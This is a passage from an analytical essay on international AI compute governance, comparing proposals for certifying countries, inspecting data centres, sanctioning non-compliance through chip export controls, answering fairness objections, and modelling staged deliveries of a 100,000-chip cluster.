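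Some related plans would use control of chips to stop AI development, not just regulate it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Its export controls would apply mainly to countries that did not join. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a similar "pause button", with fines for data centres and seizure of illicit chips. Compliance with a numerical limit is easier to judge than the quality of a safety test, but a country with a leading developer would lose far more by giving up frontier AI than by licensing it.

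### Practice, inspectors and small steps

Cambodia's textile quotas rewarded what factories did, and the ILO sent its own monitors into them. GSP+ mostly rewards ratification of conventions. Trager and colleagues come closest to the Cambodian approach, at least in intention, because they want the IAIO to judge results. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that assesses governments' work against money laundering, does this by rating them on 11 outcomes as well as reading their laws. But a country with no frontier developer has no results to show. Its first certificate would have to rest on a statute, a budget and some newly hired staff, so it would resemble ratification under GSP+.

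Inspection would be least independent in the countries with the leading developers. Foreign inspectors might take trade secrets, so Trager and colleagues leave the inspection of firms to each firm's own government. The IAIO would inspect firms itself only where a government asked it to. A small country could get cheap and credible inspection, much as Cambodia did, while American officials would inspect American developers. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient with their national champions, and other members that depend on a champion's models might not press its government hard.

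Belfield's agency would enter data centres itself, though perhaps only to check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Even that could take a long time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Belfield's model for the agency, agreed its standard inspection terms in the early 1970s, which by Belfield's count was thirteen years after it was founded. Until inspections began, the AI agency would have to check what companies published against the rules and independent test results.

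Gomes's proposal relies less on anyone's honesty. If the hardware worked, it could show how much computation a training run had used, regardless of who owned the data centre. The chips would also attest that a safety evaluation had taken place, but they couldn't show whether the developer had tested the model carefully, because a weak evaluation would produce the same log entry as a good one.

The plans also differ in how soon they reach the most severe penalty. O'Keefe's main sanction is expulsion and Belfield's is halting large chip orders, so both look more like full withdrawal of a tariff preference than the loss of one year's bonus. The trade record suggests that suppliers would hesitate to use these sanctions. Gomes's sequence is closer to the EU's fishing cards, which start with a warning.

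The international bodies that Trager and colleagues use as models also take smaller steps. The Financial Action Task Force has a grey list for countries with weak controls and a black list for worse cases. In aviation, countries can get help before they are punished. After ICAO auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. A certified country's own regulator could also revoke the licence of a single data centre or developer, which would keep one firm's misconduct from becoming a dispute between governments. The labour mechanism in Mexico tries to do the same.

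### Who pays, and who can waive the rule

Stopping chip orders would reduce chipmakers' sales and slow the growth of the recipient's data centres. Belfield would limit the damage by covering only the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Expulsion under O'Keefe's plan would also cut off software. Hospitals and shops would lose their models, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, even though they had nothing to do with the developer their government had failed to supervise. The costs of Burga's plan would fall on chip companies that did not improve their products and on their customers. The US government would lose little by refusing a certificate, so the threat is believable, but it targets American companies.

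India never signed the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters nevertheless exempted it from their rule against supplying countries without full safeguards, after the United States, which wanted closer ties with India, lobbied for the exemption. Exporters of AI chips would face the same temptation to exempt countries they want closer ties with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

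Trager and colleagues propose what Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls the "strong" form of enforcement. In the basic form, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. The strong form requires a country to write those restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, so a member that kept supplying an uncertified friendly country would be breaking the standard itself.

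An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the Netherlands sells €1 billion of chipmaking equipment a year to a friendly country that has just lost its certificate, and €20 billion of AI-related goods to the other members. In the basic form, the Dutch government loses €1 billion by enforcing the rule and nothing directly by ignoring it. In the strong form, ignoring the rule puts the €20 billion at risk. If the chance of the IAIO withdrawing the Dutch certificate in response is above 5 per cent, the Netherlands can expect to lose less by enforcing the rule.

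In the earlier model, L is still €1 billion, but the risk to the country's own certificate now appears with G and R on the other side of the inequality. States usually punish too little because each would like another to bear the cost. Here, members would have to act together to change the rule if they wanted to avoid punishing.

The strong form would restrain the Netherlands much more than it would restrain the United States. If the United States kept supplying a friendly country, the other members would have to stop trading in AI with the United States, whose companies own most of the world's compute, and few would do so. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to its basic form, if it survived at all. They also expect the strong form to need more political will at the start.

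If losing a certificate automatically cut off a country's chip supply, its friends would probably also shift their lobbying from the penalty to the audit finding, arguing that the country had not failed. AGOA allows similar lobbying because the president alone judges a country's progress. A mandatory penalty is therefore only as strict as the body that issues the certificates, and Trager and colleagues would consider reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

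### The fairness objection

These proposals would give a few states great power over countries with little compute and no vote. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres offering the type of chip that AI needs. Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous technology and states that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, might particularly resent the agreement.

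Such resentment would have a history. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts that American officials once had to decide whether India could buy a Cray supercomputer, and faced the same question about Brazil and Israel two years later. Present buyers also complain of unpredictability. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, points out that companies in countries under partial restrictions face legal uncertainty that they can't remove by complying, because the rules change with American domestic politics.

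This complaint applies less to GSP+, since its conditions come from treaties that developing countries could help negotiate. The difference also affects enforcement, because a government that had no say in a rule has little reason to enforce it beyond what the auditors check.

One reply is to share the benefits of AI. O'Keefe proposes requiring the countries that gain most from it to contribute to programmes for the others, and wants the recipients to lead in deciding what they get. The options include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity reserved for a country's own needs, training and cash. O'Keefe admits that some people in developing countries think similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

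This reply is in tension with O'Keefe's other aim that benefit-sharing should survive defection, meaning that a country should not be able to break the rules and keep the chips or model weights. Subsidised access to a model on an American server meets that test because the supplier can end it. But that also leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier, which is much of what the critics object to. Training and cash are harder to take back, so they address the objection better but give the supplier less leverage.

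The other reply is to share the rule-making. Trager and colleagues would put countries without frontier developers on the IAIO's board, alongside technical experts and civil society. They acknowledge that giving powerful states extra influence makes an organisation less fair, but think those states may otherwise refuse to join. Gomes's proposal would go further. No single government could switch off chips, because several parties would have to sign the instruction. Rules would expire unless members renewed them, and civil society groups could challenge decisions before independent reviewers. The United States would have to give up a power it used against Anthropic's foreign customers within days, and none of these plans gives a very convincing reason for it to do so.

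A simpler test of fairness is whether the supplier meets its own standard. The United States would currently fail the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch, because it has no federal licensing law. Members that applied the standard strictly would have to refuse chips to the United States, even though its companies design them. Trager and colleagues' plan and Belfield's both date from years when American regulation seemed to be advancing, and Belfield's builds on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States began reviewing models before release under the June 2026 order, and these reviews might satisfy part of the standard.

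### 100,000 chips, at once or in instalments

Suppose a country with no frontier developer wants a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of such a cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Every other number in this example is illustrative:

- Each chip costs $40,000. It is worth $5,000 a year to the country after all costs, for five years, or $25,000 in total.
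- Passing a licensing law and opening a testing body costs $20 million.
- Enforcing the law properly costs another $100 million a year, mainly because some developers delay their models or go elsewhere.
- If the country stops enforcing, there is a 30 per cent chance each year that an audit reveals it and the supplier cancels all later deliveries.

If the supplier delivers everything at signing, the country will sign, because it spends $20 million to get chips it values at $2.5 billion. The supplier then has nothing left to withhold, so the country can save $100 million a year by letting the law lapse and risks nothing unless it wants more chips.

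Suppose the supplier sends 20,000 chips a year. It ships the first batch once auditors have confirmed that the law is in force and the testing body has staff. Each later batch depends on an audit of the previous year.

| Year | Chips delivered | Chips still to come | Value still to come | Expected loss from not enforcing | Expected loss if all chips came on signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 80,000 | $2.0 billion | $600 million | $0 |
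| 2 | 40,000 | 60,000 | $1.5 billion | $450 million | $0 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 40,000 | $1.0 billion | $300 million | $0 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 20,000 | $0.5 billion | $150 million | $0 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With instalments, enforcement is worth its $100 million cost for four years. In the fifth year, the country is in the same position as if it had received everything in a single delivery. The cluster also reaches full size that year, when it is most likely to attract a frontier developer. The supplier could keep enforcement worthwhile by always having four further deliveries on order, including replacements for the oldest chips, which would hold the expected loss at $600 million. Belfield's plan also relies on the need to keep buying new chips.

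The early audits would have little to examine because no developer would have arrived yet. Auditors could instead ask the new testing body to evaluate a public model whose abilities other laboratories have already measured, and compare its results with theirs. This would test the body's competence, but not its willingness to stand up to an important local employer.

Cancelling everything is also a harsher penalty than the supplier needs. If it held back only 5,000 chips after a failed audit, the country would lose $125 million in value. If the country thought this penalty was 90 per cent likely, its expected loss would be about $113 million, still more than the cost of enforcement. The supplier would forgo $200 million in sales, compared with $3.2 billion if it cancelled 80,000 chips after the first year. It would be much more willing to impose the smaller penalty, so the country might believe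 the threat.

With instalments, however, the recipient gets 300,000 chip-years of use over the first five years instead of 500,000, a difference worth $1 billion. It recovers some of this later, because the last chips delivered keep working for longer and may belong to a newer generation. But a rival supplier offering immediate delivery and no audits would have an obvious advantage.

The country also bears the risk that deliveries stop for reasons unrelated to its conduct. If that risk is 10 per cent a year, a country that passes every audit still has only a 66 per cent chance of receiving all four batches after the first. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and enforceable guarantees of continued access. In this example, the contract could require the supplier to deliver within a fixed period after the country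 passes an audit, or pay compensation. Without such a promise, a cautious government would try to get all 100,000 chips at once.
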